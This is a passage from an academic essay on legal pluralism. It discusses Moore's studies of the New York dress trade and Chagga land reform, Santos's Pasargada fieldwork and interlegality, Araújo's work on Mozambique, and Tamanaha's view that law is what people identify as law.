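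She also inferred that people in the trade obeyed at least some legal rules for the same reasons they obeyed its customs, which were to stay in business and keep their good name. This is plausible, but her account relies so heavily on one informant that it cannot show how often this was true, or how people behaved when a dispute did reach court.

The case does show why Griffiths preferred fields to corporations. The union and the employers' association were corporate bodies with formal rules, but the rules about gifts and favours, which largely decided who got work, belonged to neither body. They grew out of daily business between the members of the two organisations. A researcher who looked for law only inside organisations would have missed these rules.

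### Land reform on Kilimanjaro

For her second case, Moore did fieldwork among the Chagga in 1968 and 1969. In 1963, the newly independent government had abolished private freehold, on the principle that land is a gift of God and belongs to everyone. It converted freeholds into government leases and gave itself the power to take away land that people used improperly.

Most Chagga farmers stayed on the same plots with the same rights, and they went on buying and selling land. Legally, they were now selling a right to use the land rather than ownership of it, but farmers and court staff barely acknowledged the difference. Population growth had changed their lives far more. There were perhaps 100,000 Chagga in 1890 and about 400,000 by the late 1960s, and nearly all the open land had gone. Few men could afford to buy a plot, so most had to inherit one or receive one from their fathers. This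 made them more dependent on their lineages, even as coffee brought cash and shops to the mountain.

The reform did affect a few groups. Church tenants received the land they occupied. In theory, people could no longer sell empty plots, but they could put up a small building and sell that. The oddest effect was on land that one lineage had lent to another. Borrowers had traditionally paid *masiro*, a yearly gift of beer or produce, to acknowledge that the lender could reclaim the land if he paid for the improvements. After 1963, borrowers began telling lenders to pay for the coffee trees, banana plants and buildings immediately or give up their claim. Lenders could seldom find the money. "The land belongs to no one," people said, and stopped paying *masiro*. The government had aimed the reform at estate owners who exploited tenant farmers, but the Chagga used it to end old loans between lineages.

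Two other reforms also had less effect than intended. The government abolished chiefs in 1963, ending their formal powers. But chiefly families had been able to pay for schooling and had friends in business, the churches and the army, so many of their relatives and associates found posts in the new administration. At the end of 1964, the ruling party organised households into cells of ten, each with a leader who passed on instructions and kept the party informed. Cell leaders could help neighbours in court by testifying for them, but they could not allocate land, and cell members still treated one another mainly as relatives and neighbours.

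Moore attributed these results to what she called the lineage-neighbourhood complex, the network of male kin and neighbours on whom a farmer depended. A father decided whether to give a son land when he married, and the son could not sue if he refused. A man in debt who wanted to sell his land had to offer it to his brothers first. Brothers also stood to inherit from a man who died without sons, so they took a close and sometimes jealous interest in one another's families. A farmer who lost the support of these people could not get a loan. If he claimed land that was rightfully his, every local witness might side against him, or his own witnesses might fail to appear in court.

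The same network enforced rules of different origins. It held illegal hearings on witchcraft, but it also made people respect garden boundaries and support poor relatives, as the law required. Moore wrote that "a semi-autonomous social field can make law its custom", just as a court or legislature can turn custom into law.

This is better evidence than the dress trade provides, because Moore watched the people she wrote about. But it covers only the first few years after the reforms, and she claimed only that the ten-house cells had not weakened the network as of 1969. Educated men with salaries could already escape some of its pressure. The borrowers' success also shows that a statute could change relations between neighbours when some of them had a reason to use it.

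In her 1973 study, Moore generally kept the word "law" for rules the state can enforce, and described the rest, including the network's, as "non-legal" but binding. Pospisil had argued that scholars should call all of them law. Moore agreed with him that groups everywhere make and enforce rules, and suggested that he had not gone far enough, because looser networks do so too. But she thought the choice of word depended on what one wanted to emphasise. Governments were constantly trying to change society by legislation, so she thought it was often important to keep track of where a rule came from. In *Law as Process*, a later book that includes the study, she used the broader word "reglementation" for rules from many sources. Griffiths noted her hesitation and called the rules law anyway, though he later gave up the term "legal pluralism".

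### The widow and her neighbours

Griffiths would count the brothers' custom as law in the village if the dead man's kin and neighbours can make a rule about his fields and get people to keep it. This holds whether parliament has approved the rule, ignored it or abolished it. The inheritance statute is also law there, so far as people act on it. A widow acts on it when she sues, and her brothers-in-law act on it if they offer her a plot because they are afraid she will sue.

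As in the dress trade, a legal right can be valuable to someone who never goes to court. Moore wrote that for a right to work this way, people must know their rights and be organised and independent enough to call on the state's power. A widow with a salary, or with a women's group that will pay for a lawyer, can believably threaten to go to court, but one who needs her husband's brothers to help with the harvest and lend her money when a child is ill probably cannot. She would also need witnesses, and most of the people who could testify about the land will have to go on living beside the brothers.

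Suppose she sues anyway and wins. The case is over for the judge, but on the strong view she has still taken the fields wrongfully under village law, even though she holds them under state law. Her neighbours may refuse to work with her, and she may end up giving the brothers half the land in return for peace. Or, if several widows win, the elders may begin to set aside a plot for every widow so that families stay out of court. Village law will then have changed under pressure from state law, though no legislator wrote the new rule.

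Griffiths's theory does not predict which of these things will happen or give the brothers a better claim. A group that can drive a widow off her land by refusing her all help has a legal order in Griffiths's sense, however unjust its rule is.

### What a state-centred account leaves out

A lawyer who starts from the state can describe most of these events by saying that the statute is valid, compliance is poor, and custom is an obstacle to enforcement. This description leaves out that people who ignore a statute are often following another rule, which has its own penalties. The dress trade would have seemed lawless to someone who had read only the union contract, but anyone who knew the trade's customs could have predicted which clauses people would break and in which season.

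A state-centred account also has trouble explaining the effects of reforms that succeed on paper. The government converted freehold into leasehold as planned, but its records would not have shown why lineages on Kilimanjaro had begun to quarrel over old loans of land. Moore drew on the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that people in a market understand their own situation far better than legislators do and can turn a legal rule into its opposite. Farmers who know exactly who lent which field to whose grandfather have a similar advantage over legislators.

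Even if a state has a near monopoly on the lawful use of force, others can make people comply by other means. Moore thought that much of the pressure to obey state law probably comes from people's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. If so, legislators who attribute all obedience to the police will expect too much from heavier penalties.

A centralist could accept all these findings and still keep the word "law" for the state, much as Moore did. Her evidence is therefore a stronger argument for studying social fields than for calling their rules law. But centralism is least useful where the state plays no part. Suppose the widow's pastor tells her she has a duty to keep the land for her children, her husband's lineage tells her to leave, and nobody thinks of going to court, so the judge in the capital has no case to decide. Griffiths would say that she is caught between two laws, and that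 to understand what she does next, we have to know what would happen to her if she broke either one.

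## Santos: overlapping legal orders and interlegality

In 1970, the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos lived for three months in one of the largest squatter settlements, or favelas, in Rio de Janeiro. More than 50,000 people lived there, on land that belonged to the state. Brazilian law gave them no right to the land, but they bought, sold, rented out and bequeathed their houses, and took their disputes to a residents' association. In *The Law of the Oppressed* (1977), Santos argued that the residents had their own law. He called the settlement Pasargada, a name from a poem by Manuel Bandeira.

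Like Griffiths, Santos held that law can exist without the state's permission. But he came to doubt that the legal orders in one place are separate enough to be counted individually.

### Selling a house in Pasargada

The state helped set up the association in 1966 so that residents would organise improvements to the settlement. People soon saw it as the place to take a problem about a house or shack. Its president was a storekeeper who had learned to read and write as an adult and had no legal training.

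A buyer and a seller would come to the office with relatives or neighbours. The president asked the seller to prove ownership and questioned both about the terms. If the poorer party was taking on too much, he might suggest a longer period for payment. An official typed the contract, the president read it aloud, and the parties and two witnesses signed it. The president then stamped it, and the association kept a copy on file. Santos compares this work to a notary's. He thinks the president asked questions mainly to establish that the association had a right to ask them.

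The parties were careful not to claim the land. One seller declared that it "does not enter in the transaction because it belongs to the State". He was selling a *benfeitoria*, a term in Brazilian law for an improvement to property. Residents used the word with officials in mind, because deliberately selling state land was a crime. But official law did not allow even the sale they described, since a permanent building could not be sold without its land. Among themselves, residents understood the sale to include the land. Santos called this an inversion of the basic norm, because land tenure that was illegal under state law was legal inside Pasargada.

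The association had squatters of its own. One man built a shack where it stored pipes for public works, and Pasargada law treated him much as state law treated Pasargada. The association let him stay because he needed shelter, but he had to promise to leave whenever it wanted the space back, and he could not sell without its approval.

### The dispute over the back room

A woman whom Santos calls Mrs CT told the association that she had paid 100 cruzeiros, about $26, for the back room of an old woman's shack. She had bought it for her sister, who had come from the countryside with nowhere to live. The sister stayed for nineteen months and then left. Now the old woman wanted to sell the whole shack, and Mrs CT wanted to sell the room. The old woman's son denied that there had been a sale and said his mother had taken the sister in because she was homeless.

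Mrs CT had witnesses but no receipt. The president told her that the association recognised only sales with a document bearing its stamp. When she kept insisting, he offered to discuss the case "according to the logic". Even if she had paid the 100 cruzeiros and the old woman gave them back, he said, Mrs CT would then owe rent for the nineteen months. At 10 cruzeiros a month, that came to 190, so she would still be 90 short. He asked whether it would not be better for both sides to forget the whole thing.

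She refused. The president warned her that her case was lost and said she could consult a lawyer if she wanted to fight. She eventually agreed to give up the key.

If Mrs CT had bought the room, she owed no rent. The president ruled against her but presented the ruling as a compromise by treating the purchase price as part payment of rent. Santos calls this "false mediation". He describes Pasargada law as strict on ethics and loose on formalism, and in another case the president was willing to accept the word of a seller's sons in place of a missing receipt. The seller's side does not seem to have disputed that sale, which may explain the difference. But the president clearly had considerable freedom to decide when a formality mattered.

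He needed to persuade people because he had little power to force them. The association had no official authority to judge anything. It could threaten to call the police but seldom did, because residents distrusted them. The president told Santos that people hardly ever refused outright to cooperate, though Santos could not establish whether this was true.

### Why he called it law

Santos defined law as "a body of regularized procedures and normative standards" that a given group considers justiciable. Under this definition, law helps to create and prevent disputes, and to settle them "through an argumentative discourse, whether or not coupled with force". "Justiciable" means fit for a third party to apply to particular cases by a definite procedure. Santos took the term from the legal theorist Hermann Kantorowicz, who included priests, tribal elders, sports umpires and gang leaders, as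 well as judges, among the possible third parties.

Santos's definition fits Pasargada well because the association had a regular procedure, residents accepted it as the body that dealt with housing disputes, and its president argued with them until they agreed. His definition is narrower than Griffiths's. The New York dress trade's rules about gifts would probably not count as law for Santos, because no third party applied them. The elders' handling of the widow's case would easily qualify.

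Santos wrote that calling these rules law was both a scientific and a political choice, because it denied the state's monopoly on making law. His politics were Marxist. He took it as "unquestionable in the case of Brazil" that the state's legal system served the bourgeoisie, and he saw Pasargada law as the weaker side of an unequal exchange between classes. The state benefited because the association kept minor conflicts out of state courts and taught residents to respect law and order. Residents gained some stability, which made it politically harder to remove them. But the military government had cleared other large favelas, often with a few hours' notice, and people in Pasargada knew it could do the same to them.

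The contracts are good evidence of this inequality, because residents had to word them with officials in mind while the state ignored Pasargada's norms. Santos's claim about why the state tolerated the favela is harder to test, and he says only that it was "probably" useful to those in power. Class also mattered inside the settlement. Its better-off residents had controlled the association, and he thought they looked after the poorest paternalistically.

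### Rhetoric, bureaucracy and violence

In later work, including *Toward a New Legal Common Sense* (2002), Santos described legal orders as mixtures of rhetoric, bureaucracy and violence. Rhetoric means deciding by persuasion, using arguments the audience already accepts. Bureaucracy means deciding by authority, through regular procedures and standards. Violence means deciding by the threat of physical force. He proposed that rhetoric has the most scope where bureaucracy and violence are weak.

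Pasargada law relied heavily on rhetoric and little on bureaucracy or violence. Modern state law relies heavily on bureaucracy and violence, and its judges can rule against people without persuading them. In the dispute over the back room, a state judge could have dismissed Mrs CT's claim because she lacked a document. The president first tried to dismiss it on that ground, but she was not persuaded, so he had to find another argument.

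The components also blend. The association's office had desks, files, a flag, rubber stamps and a typewriter, which few residents knew how to use. The association used these trappings of bureaucracy largely to persuade, because they made its decisions look official. Even its summons was worded as an invitation to come and "treat matters of his interest".

The contrast with state law rests on uneven evidence, because Santos watched the association at work but chose not to study how poor people used the state's legal services. Judges and court clerks also talk people into settlements, and if he had studied a Rio courtroom in the same way, he might have found more rhetoric there than he expected.

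### Law as a map

In *Law: A Map of Misreading* (1987), Santos compared legal orders to maps. A map that reproduced every detail of the land would be as large as the land and useless, so mapmakers have to distort the land through scale, projection and symbolization. Santos argued that laws distort social life in the same ways.

A large-scale map shows a small area in detail, while a small-scale map shows a large area in outline. Santos classed local law as large-scale, state law as medium-scale and global law as small-scale. His example was a labour dispute in a factory subcontracted by a multinational company.

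Suppose the workers stop work because the manager has raised the production quota. At the scale of the factory's own code, which covers discipline, the pace of work and the handling of grievances, the dispute is the central event, and it matters who said what to which supervisor. Under national labour law, the same stoppage is one episode in the country's industrial relations. Officials will ask whether the workers followed the rules on strikes, and the government may be considering inflation, wages policy and the strength of the unions. At the global scale, the rules of international subcontracting apply, and the dispute is a tiny detail to the multinational, which is concerned with whether the goods will arrive on time.

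Santos argues that the three legal orders regulate different objects, even though an onlooker would see only one dispute. The workers could therefore win in a labour court and still lose their jobs a few months later, when the multinational switches to another supplier without breaking any rule.

A map's projection determines what appears at the centre, where the map is usually most accurate, and what appears at the distorted edges. Santos places private economic dealings at the centre of modern state law. In Pasargada law, he places land and housing at the centre and crime at the edge. He was in the association's office when a sixteen-year-old girl came in with her baby and said that her stepfather had raped her and she had fled. The president said that this was a matter for the police. She replied that she did not want to denounce anyone and had only hoped the association might know of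 a room to rent.

Symbolization is the choice of signs. Santos distinguished a "Homeric" style of law, which turns the flow of life into separate formal events described in abstract terms, from a "biblical" style, which uses vivid and emotional language and keeps events in their context. One Pasargada document, in which a paralysed resident left a house to a couple, comes close to the biblical style. It repeatedly mentions the couple's love, care and tenderness. Santos thought the repetition served a legal purpose, because it presented the gift as payment for services and so made it harder for relatives to challenge.

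Laws differ from maps in that they help to create the facts they regulate, as Santos accepted. A sale or a lease, unlike a mountain, exists only because some body of rules makes it one. The idea of scale remains useful despite this difference, because it explains how officials at different levels can each describe a dispute accurately and still misunderstand one another.

### Interlegality

Santos introduced the term "interlegality" in the same article. Nickel's *Interlegalidad* (2015) reproduces the main passage, in which Santos rejects the older anthropological view of legal orders as separate entities in one political space. He sees them instead as overlapping and mixing in people's minds and actions, both in crises and in routine life. The mixture is uneven and unstable because the orders are not synchronized. International lawyers have since borrowed the word for cases that fall under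 several regimes at once.

Griffiths did not think legal orders were sealed off from one another either, but he needed to be able to tell them apart to compare societies. Interlegality focuses on a person who draws on several orders at once and may not keep track of which order each argument comes from.

Another Pasargada dispute illustrates the difference. Mrs BW had lent a shack to Miss AM, who was sleeping on the street with her children, and wanted it back for a sister who had just arrived from the countryside. Each woman said her side needed shelter more and attacked the other's character. Mrs BW then said that she worked in a lawyer's home and that he had told her she had the right to repossess the shack. The president gave Miss AM thirty days to leave, and she reluctantly agreed. Later that day, very drunk, she told Santos that she was staying because a friend who was a sergeant in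 the military police had assured her that nobody could force her out. She added that the plot lay outside Pasargada.

The women combined two legal orders, Pasargada's and the state's. Both went to the association and appealed to someone connected with the state, and Miss AM also relied on a point about the association's territory. Counting the legal orders would correctly give two, but it would not show how the women combined them. The brothers who defend a village custom by citing a United Nations declaration combine legal orders in a similar way.

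Still, the 1977 study gives some support to the idea of separate orders. Santos found that two contradictory ideas of legality could coexist in Rio so long as people kept their jurisdictions apart. Residents worked to maintain this separation, for example by writing *benfeitoria* in a contract. So a boundary between legal orders may be both real and porous. In *The Heterogeneous State and Legal Pluralism in Mozambique*, Santos later called such porous boundaries "legal hybridization", drawing on research into community courts and traditional authorities.

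### Where law comes from, and how it can oppress

Santos also wanted to identify the social settings that produce law. In *Toward a New Legal Common Sense*, he listed six, each with its own form of law and its own main form of power.

| Setting | Form of law | Main form of power |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Domestic law | Patriarchy |
| Workplace | Production law, such as a factory code | Exploitation of workers |
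| Marketplace | Exchange law, such as merchants' customs | The hold of commodities over people |
| Community | Community law, such as Pasargada's | Unequal treatment of insiders and outsiders |
| Citizenship | State law | Domination by the state |
| World | Rules of the world economy and of relations between states | Unequal exchange between countries |

In practice these forms of law combine. A divorce, for example, may involve state law, the habits of the household and the opinions of the neighbours.

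Santos saw nothing inherently good or progressive in legal pluralism, and thought the law of the household or the factory could be more despotic than the law of a democratic state. When liberal thinkers reserved the word "law" for the state, they made the power of husbands and employers look like a private matter. People could then regard their society as democratic because its parliament was, even though they spent most of their lives under rules they had never voted on. On this view, calling a factory's code "law" draws attention to power that needs limits.

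His fieldwork includes a case that supports the warning better than he seems to have noticed. Mr GM wanted to sell his house. State law required his wife's consent, but she had left nine months earlier. He told the president that he had built the house by his own efforts and that her name was not on any of the receipts for materials. The president, who knew that she had left with another man and thought she had behaved badly, let the sale go ahead. He had the couple's eldest son sign as an extra witness, which would make it harder for her to object later.

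Santos presents this as a humane use of a flexible rule. A wife's consent matters because she has normally helped to create the household's wealth, so it matters less if she has not. But nobody asked her whether she had. The president relaxed the formality that protected her, and she lost her say over the house because of her husband's word and her reputation, in a hearing she did not know about. Santos did say that he did not want to romanticise Pasargada, and that the informality he admired was not a sufficient guarantee against injustice, manipulation or abuse.

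### Is the concept too broad?

The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner found Santos's version of legal pluralism attractive but imprecise. According to Nickel, Teubner complained that Santos used vague words such as "interpenetrating" and "superimposed" to answer the crucial question of how social and legal rules connect. Nickel also worries that the concept of interlegality is too broad. If a norm can become part of interlegality as soon as somebody presents it as a legal claim, then the man who carried out the 2011 terrorist attack in Oslo was taking part too, because he claimed a right to resist multicultural policies.

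Santos's 1977 definition excludes that case because the attacker had only his own conviction, and no group treated it as a standard for a third party to apply. A mafia whose boss hears disputes under settled rules might well meet the definition, and many people will dislike that result. Given his warning about despotic law, Santos could accept it without approving of the mafia.

Santos's six settings are more problematic. In many households the person who makes the rules also judges disputes, with no third party or regular procedure. If a father's orders count as "domestic law", Santos has stretched his own definition, and it is hard to explain why the favours in the dress trade should not count too. Limiting the list to six settings restricts where law can be found, but a researcher still has to decide which rules within a household or market are law.

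In *Toward a New Legal Common Sense*, Santos replied "Why not?" to those who asked why he used the word "law" for all these forms of ordering. He pointed out that people speak of herbal and traditional medicine even though the official health system may recognise neither. He saw no reason to treat law differently, and thought that restricting the word to official law was itself a political act.

This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks official recognition decides what counts as law, but it does not tell us where law ends. We can recognise herbal medicine as medicine because its practitioners try to heal the sick, and law needs some comparable feature to distinguish it from manners or family habits. The 1977 definition includes such a feature, a third party who applies standards to disputes, so Santos's best defence is to keep it.

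Nickel concludes that interlegality is still useful for description, but that attempts to do more with it have so far failed. He cites Ralf Michaels, who found the concept hard to apply even in the field of law that decides which country's rules govern a case. The judge in the widow's case would have the same difficulty, because interlegality helps explain why the widow and the brothers argue as they do but provides no rule for choosing between them.

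### Araújo's maps of Mozambique

In *Legal pluralism as co-presence*, Araújo (2024), a sociolegal researcher who did years of fieldwork in Mozambique, revives the comparison of law to maps. She sets aside what she calls the "endless debate about what is law". She argues that every map distorts, but that the real harm comes from treating one map as the only valid one. By "co-presence" she means accepting different legal orders as contemporaries that people can learn from, instead of ranking them as earlier and later stages of progress.

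From 2008 to 2010, she did fieldwork in the centre of Maputo, the capital, where state courts are close by and levels of schooling are the highest in the country. When she asked a trainer in conflict resolution whether local leaders settled disputes there, the trainer laughed and said that people did that in the suburbs. A police officer told her much the same. She eventually concluded that people in the city centre also had, used and wanted ways of resolving disputes outside the state courts. Her informants had overlooked these methods because they associated them with the past.

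The country's community courts show what can happen when a state recognises other forums and then neglects them. A 1992 law placed these courts outside the judiciary but did not regulate their funding or how their judges were recruited. Araújo found them working with little support. Some judges improvised well, but others violated basic rights.

Araújo (2025), in *Law as Imagination*, goes further and treats law as a "system of imagination", where people contest authority, meaning and what is possible. Her 2024 article had already suggested looking for new legal maps in the music and poetry of city outskirts. This is broader than Santos's 1977 definition, which would exclude a song because no third party applies it. A song may change what listeners think a widow deserves, but a researcher who wants to know which rule determined who got her fields will need a narrower concept of law.

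Araújo's historical argument is more useful for that purpose. Colonial administrators who wanted to write down "customary law" appointed chiefs and elders as their informants. These were mostly older men, who benefited from customs that kept land and women under their control, and officials seldom recorded what women or younger people thought the custom was. When an elder says that fields pass to a dead man's brothers, he may therefore be accurately repeating what elders have said for a century, but his statement may be poor evidence of what people in the village accept. A researcher would also have to ask the widows to find that out.

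## Tamanaha: law is what people identify as law

Brian Tamanaha thinks scholars should stop defining law and find out what people in a given place regard as law. Griffiths and Santos, by contrast, each defined law first and then looked for what fitted the definition. Tamanaha came to his view gradually, after his 1993 attack on legal pluralism, which many readers took for a defence of the state-centred view.

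### Two ways for a norm to exist

In his 1993 article "The Folly of the 'Social Scientific' Concept of Legal Pluralism", Tamanaha argued that anyone who recognizes non-state law will end up classifying all social control as law. He also argued that state and non-state norms exist in different ways, which Woodman found the more important argument for distinguishing state from non-state law.

Tamanaha distinguished state norms, which exist because the state's institutions identify and enforce them, from social norms, which exist because people live by them. If parliament passes an inheritance act and the courts treat it as valid, it is law even in a village where nobody has heard of it. But if families in the village stopped giving a dead man's land to his brothers, and nobody minded, that custom would no longer exist, whatever an elder might say. Tamanaha accepted that groups other than the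 state may have institutions for identifying and enforcing norms, but he thought their norms consisted essentially of "concrete patterns of social ordering", a phrase he borrowed from Marc Galanter. A custom could become state law if the right officials recognised it. He concluded that state norms and social norms differ in kind, and that this was a reason to keep the word "law" for state norms.

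Woodman saw that the argument, if sound, would seriously undermine the concept of legal pluralism. Legal pluralism is supposed to be the coexistence of two or more things of the same type, and a statute and a custom would no longer be of the same type.

Woodman replied that, for a social scientist, state law combines two social facts. People comply with its norms to some extent, and lawyers and judges use certain kinds of argument in court every day. Custom similarly controls behaviour to some extent, and people settle particular questions with arguments that others in the group accept as sound. Woodman thought the two looked so different mainly because lawyers write most of the literature on state law and discuss whether rules are valid, while social scientists write most of the literature on non-state law and describe what people do. He called this a difference of emphasis in the available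 sources.

Santos's fieldwork supports Woodman. When the president of the residents' association in Pasargada told Mrs CT that the association recognised only sales with a stamped document, he was identifying a valid sale much as a registrar would. Still, Tamanaha had noticed a real difference, since a litigant can revive a statute that has lain unused for decades, whereas it is hard to say how a custom still exists once everyone has abandoned it. But a rule in a sacred text can also survive long neglect, so this difference does not neatly separate the state from other groups.

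### An apology, and some years in Yap

In *Scientific Versus Folk Legal Pluralism*, Tamanaha (2021) writes that rereading the article almost three decades later gave him "a rush of embarrassment". He calls it obnoxious in tone, overconfident and less than fully informed, and says he would remove the vitriol if he could. He also says it misled many readers into thinking he opposed the idea of non-state law, although he had written in its conclusion that certain norms and institutions, in pre-state societies and in postcolonial societies with weak states, "can and should be called law or law-like".

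This passage only partly clears Tamanaha, since something "law-like" need not be law. Woodman took him to reserve the word "law" for the state. So did von Benda-Beckmann, who summed up the 1993 position in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* as "law is law as defined by us", where "us" means lawyers. But the passage does bear out Tamanaha's claim that he was criticizing a definition made for social science, not telling villagers that they had no law.

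Before he became an academic, Tamanaha was an assistant attorney general in Yap, in Micronesia. Twining (2003) quotes his account of the job at length in the review essay *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law*. The United States had supplied all of the state's law, and most of the people who ran the system were American expatriates like him. The law prohibited discrimination in a place with a thriving caste system. It used adversarial trials, though people there preferred to reach consensus. The Yapese expected the community to respond to an offence, which the state regarded as vigilantism. Even the land statutes relied on common-law forms of ownership, while under local ideas the community and a chief could own the same land at once. Yap held democratic elections, but most candidates stood unopposed because nobody could win without the approval of traditional leaders.

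Many people feared or avoided the state's law, which was in English. Tamanaha wrote that it was "like an alien presence in their midst" and dealt mostly with running the government itself. Customary law handled a range of legal matters, often more effectively than the state did.

This is one official's recollection of a small place, and Twining points out that some would still call the state's law effective there, because nobody challenged it. But Yap is a difficult case for more than one theory. A legal centralist would have to say that the Yapese had no law except what was imported from America. Someone who identifies law with the rules that actually order people's lives would have trouble counting the imported law as law. Tamanaha wanted to say that both the imported law and the rules the Yapese lived by were law.

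### Identification instead of definition

In *A non-essentialist version of legal pluralism* (2000), Tamanaha blamed the field's lack of progress on concepts of law that rely on a function and a supposed essence. He set out his alternative, conventional identification, more fully the next year in the book *A General Jurisprudence of Law and Society*, where he wrote that "law is whatever people identify and treat through their social practices as 'law'", or as *droit*, *Recht* and so on.

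People usually define a man-made thing by its function and form. *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* gives the example of a chair, which is a seat (function) with legs and a back (form). Tamanaha thinks this method fails for law because laws vary too much and change over time. Church law, for instance, once governed marriage, inheritance and defamation across western Europe. It later lost its authority over the general public, and the Catholic Church now uses it to govern its own affairs. A definition that fitted Church law in the thirteenth century might therefore not fit it today.

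Tamanaha built his position by removing parts of Hart's theory. Hart thought that a legal system exists only if people generally obey its primary rules and its officials accept its secondary rules. Tamanaha dropped both conditions and treated the union of primary and secondary rules as a description of state law alone. He also dropped any requirement that law keep order, settle disputes, form a system or have institutions. He kept Hart's idea that law depends on social practice, but he let anyone in the social setting identify the law, whereas Hart relied on officials.

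The definition that remains is simple and often matches ordinary speech. People regard the legal systems of France and Massachusetts as law, but not the internal rules of Saint Laurent or Harvard, even though both institutions enforce their rules. Some results are more surprising. Natural law, the idea that some principles bind everyone whatever governments decide, counts as law where people believe in it and act on it, as Martin Luther King's followers did in their campaign of civil disobedience. A regime that people obey only out of fear also has law if they identify and treat its orders as law.

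Tamanaha requires that "sufficient people with sufficient conviction" consider something to be law and act on that belief in ways that have some influence, so one person's eccentric use of the word "law" is not enough. He admits that this requirement is vague and says he meant to set a low threshold.

Tamanaha's test gives different results from the other pluralists' approaches. Griffiths would count the New York dress trade's rules about gifts as law. The rules probably fail Tamanaha's test, because Moore recorded people presenting the gifts as acts of friendship. Santos said that calling Pasargada's rules law was a scientific and political choice. Tamanaha leaves that choice to the residents, so a researcher would have to find out what they thought. He has since used the same approach against two theorists of global legal pluralism, Paul Berman and Ralf Michaels.

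### Folk and scientific legal pluralism

Tamanaha describes his disagreement with Griffiths as one between folk and scientific legal pluralism, a distinction Griffiths had drawn in a 1984 essay. A scientific pluralist defines law for the purposes of a theory and counts as law whatever fits the definition. A folk pluralist starts from what people in a given setting regard as law.

In the 1984 essay, Griffiths said that concepts such as law can figure in sociological theory only if they refer to "identifiable social facts", and that researchers should ultimately be able to quantify variation in those facts. On this approach, the people under study have no special authority over what counts as law, just as a zoologist classes a whale as a mammal even if sailors call it a fish.

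A village council's ruling, however, has force partly because people take it to be law, whereas whales would have lungs whatever anyone thought of them. Tamanaha treats law as something people construct together, like a school or a church, so he thinks their understanding of it is part of the subject. This is a good reason to record what people call law, but not by itself a reason to let their usage settle what researchers should call law. Researchers often describe social practices in terms the participants would not use, as when economists measure inflation in countries where few people could define it.

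By 2006, Griffiths had decided that sociologists of law would do better to leave the word "law" out of their theories. He credited two of Tamanaha's articles, and one by the Dutch scholar G. van den Bergh, with helping him see this. He did not become a folk pluralist, though. He still wanted a science, but one of social control.

### Community law, regime law and cross-polity law

Tamanaha has no definition from which to derive types of law, so he generalises from what people in many societies have recognised as law and arrives at three broad categories.

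Community law is the body of rules people use to arrange their daily affairs, including rules on property, marriage, debt and personal injury. A custom that gives a dead man's fields to his brothers is an example. Regime law supports the power of whoever governs, and includes laws on taxes, military service and sedition. Cross-polity law deals with matters between or across organised polities. Examples include treaties and fatwas that Muslims in several countries follow.

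The categories are useful for studying history. Tamanaha observes that the Roman, Ottoman and British empires imposed regime law to protect their own interests but let local communities keep their own laws and tribunals for everyday matters. The subjects of community law have changed little over time, while regime law has grown enormously in the past two centuries as states have become more bureaucratic. Many states now combine all three categories in one legal system, which makes it easy to assume that law has always been unified in this way.

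In the widow's dispute, the brothers rely on community law and the widow on the inheritance statute. The United Nations declaration and the convention they cite are both cross-polity law. Since both sides draw support from abroad, the case is not one of a local tradition resisting the outside world.

The statute is harder to classify. Tamanaha calls it "state law" when he describes disputes like this one. It comes from the governing regime, but it deals with inheritance, which he lists as a matter for community law. His categories seem to sort laws partly by subject and partly by source, so a statute on family land doesn't fit neatly into either. It may be most helpful to say that two versions of community law conflict over the same fields, one that villagers have kept up over generations and another that parliament wrote.

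Tamanaha also suggests that researchers in such a case compare the power of the institutions on each side, by finding out whether the court can enforce its orders and who supports the elders. They should then study how people use those institutions, since the widow may believe in the statute or may go to court only to get a better offer from the brothers. Finally, they should study the wider effects, such as who will hold land in the district if many widows do the same.

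On Tamanaha's view, both the custom and the statute are law because enough people identify and treat each as law. The custom doesn't need the judge's approval to be law. But this view doesn't help the judge decide the case, and Tamanaha doesn't claim that it does. He thinks "What is law?" is an almost entirely theoretical question that judges rarely ask.

### Circularity and translation

An obvious objection is that the test is circular, because we can't tell what people are calling "law" unless we already know what the word means. Tamanaha concedes that an inquirer needs a rough idea of law to start with, just as someone studying what people regard as chairs needs a rough idea of a chair. He thinks we have one, because shared notions of law go back thousands of years, to Hammurabi's Code, Greek law and the Torah, and have since spread around the world through trade, migration and colonisation.

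Tamanaha's definition is circular, but it works well enough for finding law. Money is roughly whatever people accept as money, and people can easily identify the local currency from that description. State-centred definitions are also circular, as von Benda-Beckmann points out: rules are legal if a legal institution issues them, and an institution is legal if it issues legal rules. But Tamanaha's definition doesn't explain why people call something law. We can say that people accept money in order to buy things and settle debts. Tamanaha has ruled out any similar statement about what law in general is for, so he can tell us where law is but says much less about what people are claiming when they use the word.

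Translation causes more trouble. Tamanaha argues that every country has state law, so most languages already have a word for it, and any such word qualifies. Where a language has several, like the Latin *ius* and *lex* or the German *Recht* and *Gesetz*, all of them count. In doubtful cases, he would include rather than exclude.

Twining thinks this is much too easy. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has 22 main entries for "law", 17 of them about human law, and he cannot find one that a researcher could choose for translation. *Recht* and *droit* can also mean a right, which "law" does not, and a language might have no equivalent word.

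Tamanaha's policy of inclusion deals with many of these cases, since a researcher can accept several words and note the differences. But his starting point, the word for the state's legal apparatus, raises another problem. Suppose villagers adopted a colonial government's word for its courts and statutes but kept an older word for the rules their elders apply. A researcher who starts from the colonial word will find that the villagers do not call their custom "law". She could decide that the older word also means something like "law", but she would then be relying on her own judgement about what the two sets of rules have in common. Scholars commonly speak of *adat* law in Indonesia, and Tamanaha includes it in his list, though Twining doubts that "law" is an exact translation of *adat*.

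### When people disagree about what is law

In Tamanaha's view, if state officials regard only the statute as law and villagers regard the custom as law, each is law for those who recognise it, and the situation is one of legal pluralism.

Disagreement within a community is harder for Tamanaha to handle. Twining's example is a study by Anthony Bradney and Fiona Cownie of a Quaker community in central England. They concluded that Quaker law existed, and found it in the obligatory method Quakers use to conduct business at their meetings. But they told Twining that they had not asked whether their informants used the term, and the Quakers' book of guidance does not contain it. If asked, some Quakers might agree that they had law, and others might find the idea absurd. Twining suspects that Tamanaha's low threshold could prove quite high in such cases.

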